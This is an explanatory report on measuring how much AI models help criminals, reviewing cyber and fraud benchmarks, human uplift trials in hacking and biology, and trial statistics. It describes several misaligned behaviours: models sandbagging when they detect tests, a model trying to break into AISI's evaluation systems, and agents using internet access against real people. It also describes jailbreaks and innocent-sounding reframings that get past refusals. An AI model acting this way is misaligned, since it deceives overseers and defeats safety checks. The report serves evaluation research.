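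Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on the challenges about avoiding detection, solving 40% of them, compared with about 6% of those about exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that other testers were paying too little attention to evasion. A single overall score would have hidden this useful finding. But the team reports the share of challenges solved and no measured savings in hours or dollars, so estimating how much time or money criminals would save still takes expert judgement, and estimating harm takes even more.

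### A test of help with fraud

Most online crime doesn't require breaking into a computer. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), working for AISI, tested whether models help with romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to get money or information from an employee. With advice from law enforcement and policy experts, they wrote a series of 12 requests for each crime, covering six stages from planning to reaching more victims. They wrote versions for a lone criminal with or without technical skills, and for an organised group. Some versions stated the criminal purpose openly, and others hid it behind an innocent one such as security research.

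An AI grader then marked each answer on two scales from 1 to 6. "Actionability" measured whether the answer gave a criminal something ready to use, and "information access" measured how far the answer went beyond what web search would provide. A refusal scored 1 and generic information scored 2.

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* summarizes its results from more than 20,000 evaluations as "limited operational uplift". For actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. For information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Hiding the criminal purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.2 for information access, while the simple jailbreaks (instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards) made no clear difference.

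This finding covers 14 models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and it can't be extended to the models of late 2026. It also isn't a measure of uplift in the strict sense, because nobody attempted a task with or without AI, and the web-search baseline was experts' intuition about what people could find online. Mai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a determined attacker would use better jailbreaks than theirs.

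AISI also concludes that safety training, rather than capability, determines the risk, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Models that others had retrained to remove their safeguards gave more help, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more for actionability. But the study included only two of these models, both small (8 and 24 billion parameters). It never tested a powerful model without safeguards, which is the case that matters most for an open-weight release. And when the requests sounded innocent, Mistral Medium had the highest average score for information access, even though it was an ordinary model with its safeguards still in place.

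The test could also miss a bottleneck. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), romance scams that lure victims into fake investments depend on trafficked or coerced workers, who keep up dozens of conversations at once. A model that could chat convincingly with victims for weeks would remove much of the need for these workers, even if it never told the scammer anything new. AISI graded information and materials, so its results would hardly have reflected this kind of help.

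### Why scores come out too low or too high

Testers can easily get less out of a model than an attacker would. In BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 repaired 90% of the flaws when it ran inside OpenAI's coding software, but only 35% inside a simpler program that the researchers had written. The developer's software isn't always better, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working attacks for 67.5% of the flaws when it ran inside the researchers' program and 57.5% inside Anthropic's software. A criminal group that spends weeks on its tools might get better results than either kind of software did.

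Refusals also lower scores, because a model that declines a task gets the same mark as one that can't do it. o3 refused 14.1% of the time in OpenAI's software and 0.37% of the time in the researchers' program, possibly because their instructions presented the work as legitimate security research. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that wording made an even larger difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 8% of the blunt requests in an older benchmark and 93% of their neutrally worded ones. A company that tests its safeguards with unrealistically blunt requests will greatly overestimate their strength.

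A model that detects a test may also do worse on purpose. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, calls this "sandbagging" and warns that it can make a model look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In December 2026, AISI reported that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening, so testers may find it harder to catch a model holding back. Sandbagging can't explain a perfect Cybench score, but it weakens the argument that a low score supports a finding of low risk.

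Scores come out too high when the answers were in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing the date each flaw became public with the date the model's training data ended. Of the $9,700 worth of flaws that models found in the Detect task, $7,920 worth became public after the training data ended, so memory can't explain most of that total. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided the problem by having new challenges written.

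Models can also cheat. In July 2026, AISI described a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems. When cheating like this works, the score no longer measures the intended task, although the break-in would still suggest hacking skill.

Unrealistic tests can overstate or understate what a model could do in a real attack. A capture-the-flag exercise normally has a solution and involves one machine or a few, while a company network may have thousands, so success on the exercise can overstate what the model would achieve in practice. Attackers can also use the open internet, while testers increasingly can't let their models do so. AISI used to allow internet access in some tests to match what an attacker would have, but it tightened its controls after AI agents used that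 access to act against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The tests are safer now, but they may underestimate what a model could do for someone without those restrictions.

### A checklist for reading a benchmark claim

- Which version of the model did the testers use, and with which safeguards? Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a score for one may be badly wrong for the other.
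- What did the testers give the model? Hints, tools, internet access and the number of attempts can each change a score several times over.
- Is the score close to the maximum? If so, it can't show how much further the model's ability goes or which of two models is better.
- If the score is low, how hard did the testers try to raise it, and did they count refusals as failures?
- Could the model have seen the answers in training or reached them by cheating?
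- Which step of which crime does the task represent, and was that step holding criminals back?
- How old is the result, and has anyone released a stronger model or better tools since?

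## What human trials in cybersecurity and biology have found

Human uplift trials measure how much better people do with a model's help, which a test of the model alone can't measure. If researchers randomly choose who gets AI, the two groups should be about equally skilled on average, so a big enough gap in their results probably comes from the AI. But trials are expensive, so most are small, and in a small trial one group can easily do better by luck. Researchers call a gap statistically significant when luck alone would rarely produce one that large, usually less than one time in twenty.

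The results so far vary a lot. In one trial, people with AI found nearly three times as many security flaws as people without it. In another, people with AI finished a laboratory procedure slightly less often than those without it.

### Novices using chatbots to hack

The most relevant trial of novices for the company with the hacking model is one that AISI commissioned from the RAND Corporation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave hacking challenges to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices, and others had technical skills or some background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, asking for advice and then carrying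 it out themselves.

The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of linked steps ending in a complete break-in. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of uplift for complete chains were mostly not statistically significant, so even the 18-point difference could be due to chance.

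Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, and did less to improve their performance on later steps. If they are right, AI may do more to raise the number of attackers than the chance that an attack succeeds, because people who would have given up early would carry on. The trial couldn't measure this, since all its participants had already agreed to attempt the tasks.

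Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both exclude everyone who failed.

Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those who were refused needed three or more follow-up messages. The same models might have helped more with their refusals removed.

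RAND's findings were out of date almost as soon as they were published in May 2026. A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a computer itself instead of telling a person what to type. Running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used no real hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

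Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what novices and technical users could not do in 2025. No novices took part in the new test, so it is strictly a test of capability, and one model had an easier task because it could build on another model's progress on the target. But the agent needed so little help that the conclusion is probably roughly right for challenges like these, which have no active defenders.

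### Experienced testers using an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial with a much clearer result. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. They sorted the participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to get AI. Everyone then had eight hours to attack an identical simulated company network. Its outer zone was open to the internet, and participants could reach the three internal networks behind it only by breaking through.

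The AI users used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. The researchers chose this model partly because it would help with authorised testing without constantly refusing. Experts checked each reported weakness and gave valid ones 1 to 8 points for severity.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per person, mean (median) | 15.3 (14) | 5.6 (2) |
| Severity score per person, mean (median) | 66 (56.5) | 27 (13) |
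| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| Machines with at least one finding, mean | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| People who got into the internal networks | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who attacked targets outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score. Luck alone would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a thousand trials. The size of the effect is less certain. The share of people who got into the internal networks was 50 percentage points higher with AI, but with only 20 people in each group, the 95% range is roughly 20 to 70 points (ignoring the pairing). The AI cost only about 5% of each participant's $150 fee.

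The three people who got inside without AI had findings on 8.0 machines on average, about the same as the 7.8 for the 13 who got inside with it. The AI therefore seems to have helped mainly with getting in, though three people are too few to be sure.

The highest score came from someone without AI. The group without AI also made 16 findings that no AI user made, 11 of them in the two most serious categories. People using the same model tended to attack in the same way, and 12 of the 13 AI users who got into the network went through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a network gateway, which no AI user did. If criminals using the same model also attack in similar ways, defenders may be able to stop many of them by closing a few routes, though a single simulated network is weak evidence for that.

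AI users also made 505 attempts against targets they had no permission to attack, most of them by four people, compared with 8 in the other group. Such attempts could get a legitimate tester into serious trouble, but they matter less to a criminal, who is attacking without permission anyway.

### Why the two hacking trials differ

The trials used different models, tasks, measures and people, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed to the results. The tool probably mattered most. RAND's participants had chatbots from 2025, while Yu and colleagues gave theirs a newer model that could act on its own and rarely refused requests. RAND's follow-up supports this explanation. It used the same challenges with a different tool, and those that almost nobody had solved became easy.

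The choice of measure also affects whether a trial finds a difference. RAND's main results counted only complete attack chains, so a person who completed most of a chain scored the same as one who gave up at once. Yu and colleagues counted every valid finding. If they had measured only whether participants broke into the outer zone, they would have found no difference, because all 40 did.

It is harder to assess how the testers' experience affected the result. RAND's results are weak evidence that skilled people gain less than novices, which would make the large gain among experienced testers more surprising. But a skilled user may know when to disregard the model's answer. One participant kept going after the model's output said there were no attacks left to try, and eventually got into the internal networks, while another accepted a similar answer and stopped.

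The NeuroGrid hacking competition provides weaker evidence. Hack The Box, the company whose platform hosted it, reports that 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams that attempted a challenge completed one, compared with 46% of human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams. Both groups are much larger than those in either trial, but the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Teams that can set up AI agents for a competition may already be better at hacking.

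### Novices in a real laboratory

The best trial of whether AI helps people finish a long, practical task comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it for the research organisation Active Site and published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. It lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off.

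The main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The tasks were so hard that only nine people succeeded, which leaves the effect of AI very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

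The AI group looked slightly better on most other measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, with the biggest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The researchers split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step.

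Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. The top of the interval is arguably the most useful number for a decision, because it suggests that a fivefold or tenfold effect is very unlikely for these models and these users. An analyst can't apply the figure to the models of late 2026 or to trained biologists.

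Whether newer models would help more depends on why the old ones helped so little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. A common explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill that nobody can learn from text, in which case a better chatbot wouldn't make much difference. Practical skill probably was a barrier too, since people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than anything else. But the accuracy of models' advice has risen since mid-2025, so a repeat of the trial with current models could turn out quite differently.

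Participants who had AI became less impressed with it as the weeks went by, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI would help with a task they haven't tried it on.

Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with only 10 participants. The results slightly favoured AI but weren't statistically significant, and a trial that small could only have detected a very large effect.

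### Written work in biology

AI helped much more when novices only had to answer questions or solve problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science and programming backgrounds, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (4.16 times, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who could use only the internet.

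The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which are from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. So better AI can't explain why one trial found a fourfold gain and the other found no clear gain. The likely reason is that a novice can copy a correct answer from a chatbot but still needs manual skill to do lab work and keep cells healthy.

The fourfold figure is close to the largest gain on any single benchmark, so it isn't typical. Much of the evidence also comes from the ten people without a science background, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

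UK AISI found a similarly large effect on a more practical writing task. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* cites AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone. The article also mentions internal AISI studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Their success is evidence of uplift only to the extent that similar novices without AI would have failed.

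Some trials of written work have found a gain, but the largest, run by Amazon, found no "material uplift" in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, published in July 2026) reports that 527 people with limited training wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. In the biology part, 90 people planned with only the internet and 49 had an unreleased AI model from the start. Half of the 90 then revised their plans with the model's help. The trial found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and a follow-up test no longer found it after Amazon had added safeguards.

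The finding of "no material uplift" is narrow because Amazon counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. A model that greatly improved first drafts but did nothing for finished plans would have passed as safe. The advantage of the rule is that Amazon fixed it in advance, so it couldn't pick whichever comparison gave a convenient answer.

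### Trials with trained biologists

Most of the biology trials use novices, but people with some training may be closer to being able to do harm. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical errors each set of instructions contained. Any one error would make the procedure fail.

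The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview, in a version without the usual refusals, made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group with only internet access, but that group had just six people. Nobody produced instructions that would have worked. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 errors would be notable, and even the best attempt had two.

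The comparison between models is less reliable than the comparison with the control group. In an earlier trial, 10 biologists using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the 6.6 averaged by those who later used the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. It seems unlikely that the newer model was worse at this. Luck and scheduling more likely explain a difference of one error between groups of ten, in which case the improvement from 6.6 to 4.3 isn't entirely reliable either.

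Anthropic's later system cards contain less of this kind of evidence. The card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, covers a trial in which five teams of three planned a biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps. In chemistry, Anthropic says the model gave non-experts significant uplift over a group with only the internet, but doesn't say how much. By September, Anthropic was warning that it might skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials probably wouldn't change its risk assessment. Skipping them may be a sensible way to save money, but it would leave outsiders with fewer trials to check the company's judgement against.

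Both cards also describe an exercise in which biologists worked with AI specialists on a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. In June, two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Three months later, with a newer model, the teams with plant disease specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had AI, so the exercise is evidence about how much expertise still matters when people have AI. To estimate how much AI helped, Anthropic relied on graders in June, who guessed that the plans the teams made in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it.

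### Whether the person adds anything

Several of these studies also tested the model by itself, and it often did as well as the people using it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone frequently beat novices who had access to models. Five unaided runs of Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. In the penetration-testing trial, the DeepSeek model working alone made 22 valid findings and scored 76, above the average for people who used it.

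When people do worse with a model than the model does alone, it is because they ask vague questions or replace its correct answers with their own wrong ones. With practice, they may do better with the same model.

The DeepSeek model working alone got a higher overall score than the average person using it, but it never got into the internal networks. It spent its time on an application that led nowhere, while people using the model told it to try something else, and 13 of the 20 got inside. This was only one unaided run, and another might have gone better. Still, it shows why an overall score can mislead, since getting inside was more dangerous than anything the model did alone.

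### How the results compare

The table lists the main trials. Results in different rows aren't on the same scale, so a fourfold gain in accuracy isn't necessarily a bigger effect than a gain of 18 percentage points on a hacking challenge.

| Trial | People | Task | AI | Main result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | Three hacking chains | Chatbots from 2025 | Easiest chain: novices +18 points, technical users +5 | Mostly not significant |
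| Yu and colleagues | 40 experienced testers | Open-ended break-in, 8 hours | Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.3 findings with AI, 5.6 without | Luck very unlikely; one network and one model |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work, 8 weeks | Leading models of mid-2025 | Core tasks: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; typical task: 1.42 times | 0.24 to 2.62 for the core ratio; 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical task |
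| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 people | Laboratory work | AI chatbots | Slightly better with AI | Not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks, up to 13 hours | Leading models of mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | 139 people with limited training | Written attack plans | Unreleased model | No material uplift | Strict rule; could miss smaller gains |
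| Anthropic | 28 biologists with PhDs | Written instructions, 16 hours | Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview | 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview significantly better than no AI, but only 6 people had no AI |

On the whole, AI helps more clearly with written work and the early steps of a task than with completing long, realistic tasks. One reason is that a complete task is more likely to include a bottleneck that AI can't help with. Another is that so few people finish the hardest tasks that a trial could easily miss a real effect. The lack of clear measured gains on complete tasks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

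Two results don't fit this pattern. AI made a large difference in the penetration-testing trial even though the task was long and fairly realistic, and Amazon's biology trial found no material gain on written work. The penetration-testing result makes sense if AI's effect depends mostly on who carries out the work. The usefulness of a chatbot's advice on a laboratory procedure depends on the skill of the person following it, whereas an agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. The laboratory results therefore shouldn't do much to reassure the company with the hacking model. The company most needs to know how much a late-2026 agent helps novice criminals, and none of these trials gave such an agent to novices.

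## Judging how far a human trial can be trusted

When researchers report "no significant difference" between people with and without AI, they mean that luck alone could easily have produced the gap they saw. AI may still have made a large difference that the trial was too small to detect. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and several of the misuse trials so far had very low power.

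### How many people a trial needs

In the Active Site laboratory trial, 6.6% of the novices without AI completed the three core tasks. Suppose AI had really doubled that rate, to 13.2%. The usual approximate formula for the number of people each group needs is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

Here *a* is the success rate without AI and *b* the rate with it. The 1.96 is the standard value for a two-sided 5% test, which looks for a difference in either direction. The 0.84 is the value for 80% power. The steps are:

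1. (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
2. (0.066 × 0.934) + (0.132 × 0.868) = 0.1762
3. (0.132 − 0.066)² = 0.004356
4. 7.84 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.004356 = about 317

With 76 people per group, about as many as in the trial, the same formula gives 80% power only if AI raises the success rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate without AI. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect about 70% of the time.

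Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, similarly estimated its power at 36% if AI doubled the odds of success (raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%) and 73% if it tripled them. Their figures are slightly more favourable than the formula's because they used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement.

They hadn't planned the trial carelessly. They had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested, and rare successes make an effect much harder to detect:

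| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 37.6% | about 86 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 317 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

This is a serious problem for research on misuse, because the tasks that worry people most are often the ones that hardly anyone completes.

The trial provides little evidence about whether AI doubled novices' chances of success, but quite a lot about how many novices would succeed with mid-2025 models in these conditions. Four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true success rate of roughly 2% to 13%. This clearly contradicts the 27% that specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted for the AI group. The trial also makes it unlikely that AI raised the success rate by more than about six percentage points.

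*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers who want to show that an effect is small consider an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large an effect they could safely ignore, then check whether the whole range of plausible effects is smaller. In the Active Site trial, the top of the range for the core tasks was 2.62 times the success rate without AI. If the company with the hacking model had a trial with that range, it could rule out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling.

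### Getting more out of few successes

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so the main comparison leaves out almost everything the other 144 did. When Hong and colleagues compared how far people got in each task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. The estimate of 1.42 times the success rate came from pooling all the tasks.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a hacking study, shows that the choice of analysis can determine whether a result is statistically significant. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those who had AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference with a 95% range of 0.16 to 1.71. The researchers also calculated an effect for each of the eight tasks and combined them. By that measure, a person with the code had a 59% chance of doing better than a person without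 it, but this result wasn't statistically significant because its range of 46% to 72% includes 50%, which would mean no effect.

Partial progress is a weaker guide to harm than success is. If everybody gets stuck at the same late step, a model that helps more people reach that step doesn't lead to more crimes. Pooling results across tasks has a similar weakness, because it uses results from easy tasks to estimate the effect on hard ones. If AI helps only with the easy tasks, the average overstates how much it helps with the hard ones.

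Choosing an analysis after seeing the data also gives researchers more chances to find an effect by luck. If they run 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, they have a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues chose their pooled model after seeing that successes were rare. Their alternative models gave similar pooled estimates, which is reassuring, but different estimates for individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, the p-value (the chance that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large) was 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for the 128 with good attendance. Without a plan written in advance, researchers could report whichever number they preferred.

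It is better to design a trial from the start to measure partial progress. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, recommend splitting a procedure into segments so that people can attempt each one even if they failed the one before. In the Active Site trial, people had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt to produce a virus, so the trial provided less evidence about virus production.

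### Biases that more participants would not remove

A bigger trial reduces the influence of luck but does not remove bias. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who described nine problems with human trials. The interviews don't provide estimates of how large the resulting biases are, so readers have to work out the direction in which each problem is likely to bias a particular result.

Control participants who secretly use AI make its effect look smaller. One interviewee expected far more cheating than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group uses it. The control group's rate rises to 25%, so AI appears to multiply the success rate by 1.6 instead of 2. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network and kept the two groups in separate spaces. Four of the 76 control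 participants said they had occasionally used AI anyway. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions, though others may have used AI without admitting it.

Uneven skill with AI also tends to lower the estimate if real attackers are more practised than the volunteers. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Uploading images might have helped them with problems they could see but not describe. Heavier users were not clearly better at growing cells, but the data are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from practice.

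Trials tend to understate the threat because researchers have to choose a narrow attack pathway in advance, while a criminal can look for the one that AI makes easiest. However, simplifying the task can make them overstate it if AI is less useful for the parts left out. Active Site's participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and RAND's hackers faced no active defenders. One interviewee worried that a hacking trial's simulated networks might be too unrealistic for the results to matter.

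An unsuitable control group can easily inflate the estimate. Trials usually compare people using AI with people using only the internet, which exaggerates what a new model adds for criminals who already use older ones. Active Site's participants could read online forums but couldn't post questions or email an expert. The AI group could still ask a chatbot, so these restrictions probably hurt the control group more.

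Blinding participants is practically impossible, because they know whether they are using a chatbot. People who expect AI to help may persist longer, which raises the estimate of its effect, or trust its mistakes, which lowers it. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can treat these reactions as part of AI's real effect, because criminals have expectations too. Researchers can still blind the graders, as Active Site did by mixing the two groups' samples and not telling the graders whose they were.

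Changes to the models during a study can raise or lower its estimate. Active Site added GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last week, so its result averages over a changing set of models. Better models normally raise the estimate, but an update can make a model less helpful. One interviewee, who was preparing a hacking trial, noticed that the same model had started refusing many more requests.

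Researchers can't recruit ransomware gangs, so they study students or professionals, who have different motives. Nobody knows whether this makes a trial overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps criminals. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures. Determined criminals might have kept going, but perhaps they would have done so with or without AI.

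Poor documentation makes all these biases harder to spot. One interviewee said that company reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an attack. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier trials includes an Anthropic laboratory trial that found no evidence of uplift, but it had only eight participants and no reported statistical method. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews, three will probably never be public, for commercial or security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether their results were more alarming than the published ones.

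Readers can add their own bias by applying a trial's results to other models or times. This usually makes them underestimate the uplift, because models improve and people get better at using them.

The biases may partly cancel each other out, but nobody has measured them well enough to know. One of the Active Site researchers, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), says it is unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect in biology. The list of problems may also be incomplete, because Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and only one of the 16 who agreed to an interview worked for an AI company.

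### Whether to test hypotheses or describe what people do

Researchers disagree about whether trials should be larger and more formal. After their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that uplift is too hard to measure. They would rather record every mistake at each stage and treat observers' notes as a main result.

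Their notes show why this can be useful. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Comparing success rates would not have revealed this problem. The problem also suggested a possible safeguard, which is to have models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment.

Staff at Los Alamos helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone. With five people per group, the usual two-sided 5% test would have found a difference only if at least four more people had succeeded with AI than without it. As a rule of thumb for larger studies, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest an AI group of about 100 people if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, so that the group can reveal successes that happen about 1% of the time.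 But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including one such success, and a single success wouldn't show that AI had caused it.

The 2026 guidelines call for much more formal design, including published plans, power calculations made in advance and blinded graders. For new claims about AI's effects, they recommend a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. At that threshold, a trial would need about 540 people per group, rather than 317, to have the same chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The guidelines also call for chat logs and interviews, so the two sides largely agree about what to record but disagree about whether a trial can produce a number worth relying on. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes trials better.

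A company that has to compare a model with a threshold needs some estimate of the effect's size, so a description without measurements isn't enough. But the 0.005 rule is poorly suited to studies of misuse. It makes researchers less likely to report an effect that doesn't exist but more likely to miss a real one, which is often the more dangerous mistake for the company. The company would learn more from the largest effect consistent with the data, and the guidelines do call for ranges as well as p-values.

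### Whether novices are the right people to study

Several of the largest trials study novices, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues likewise suspect that their participants often couldn't recognise a wrong answer. If trained people benefit first, a company that waits for novices to succeed before it responds will act too late.

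The best argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber skilled hackers. Suppose a country has 10 million people who could use an AI agent and 20,000 skilled hackers, and that one person in 10,000 from each group would attempt a certain attack. That makes 1,000 novices and two skilled hackers. If AI raised the novices' chance of success from 1% to 2%, it would add 10 successful attacks, while raising the skilled hackers' chance from 40% to 80% would add fewer than one.

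Skilled hackers may be much more likely than other people to attempt a cyberattack, and they can do more damage per attack. The company therefore needs evidence about both groups. Trials with novices are more relevant to common crimes, where the number of attackers matters most, and trials with skilled people to rare, very damaging ones.

The NeuroGrid hacking competition shows how hard it is to say whether AI helps stronger or weaker teams more, because the answer depends partly on the measure. Help Net Security reports that AI-assisted teams had the largest advantage in solve rates among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes large productivity gains for experienced teams in the same competition and weaker results for less skilled ones.

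Skilled people are harder to study because there are fewer of them and they differ more from one another. Researchers can reduce the effect of these differences by having each person do one task with AI and a similar one without it, then comparing that person's two results. The two tasks have to be equally hard, and half the participants should start with AI in case they learn something from the first task. METR's article recommends piloting trials with experts now, since it will take time to work out how to run them well.

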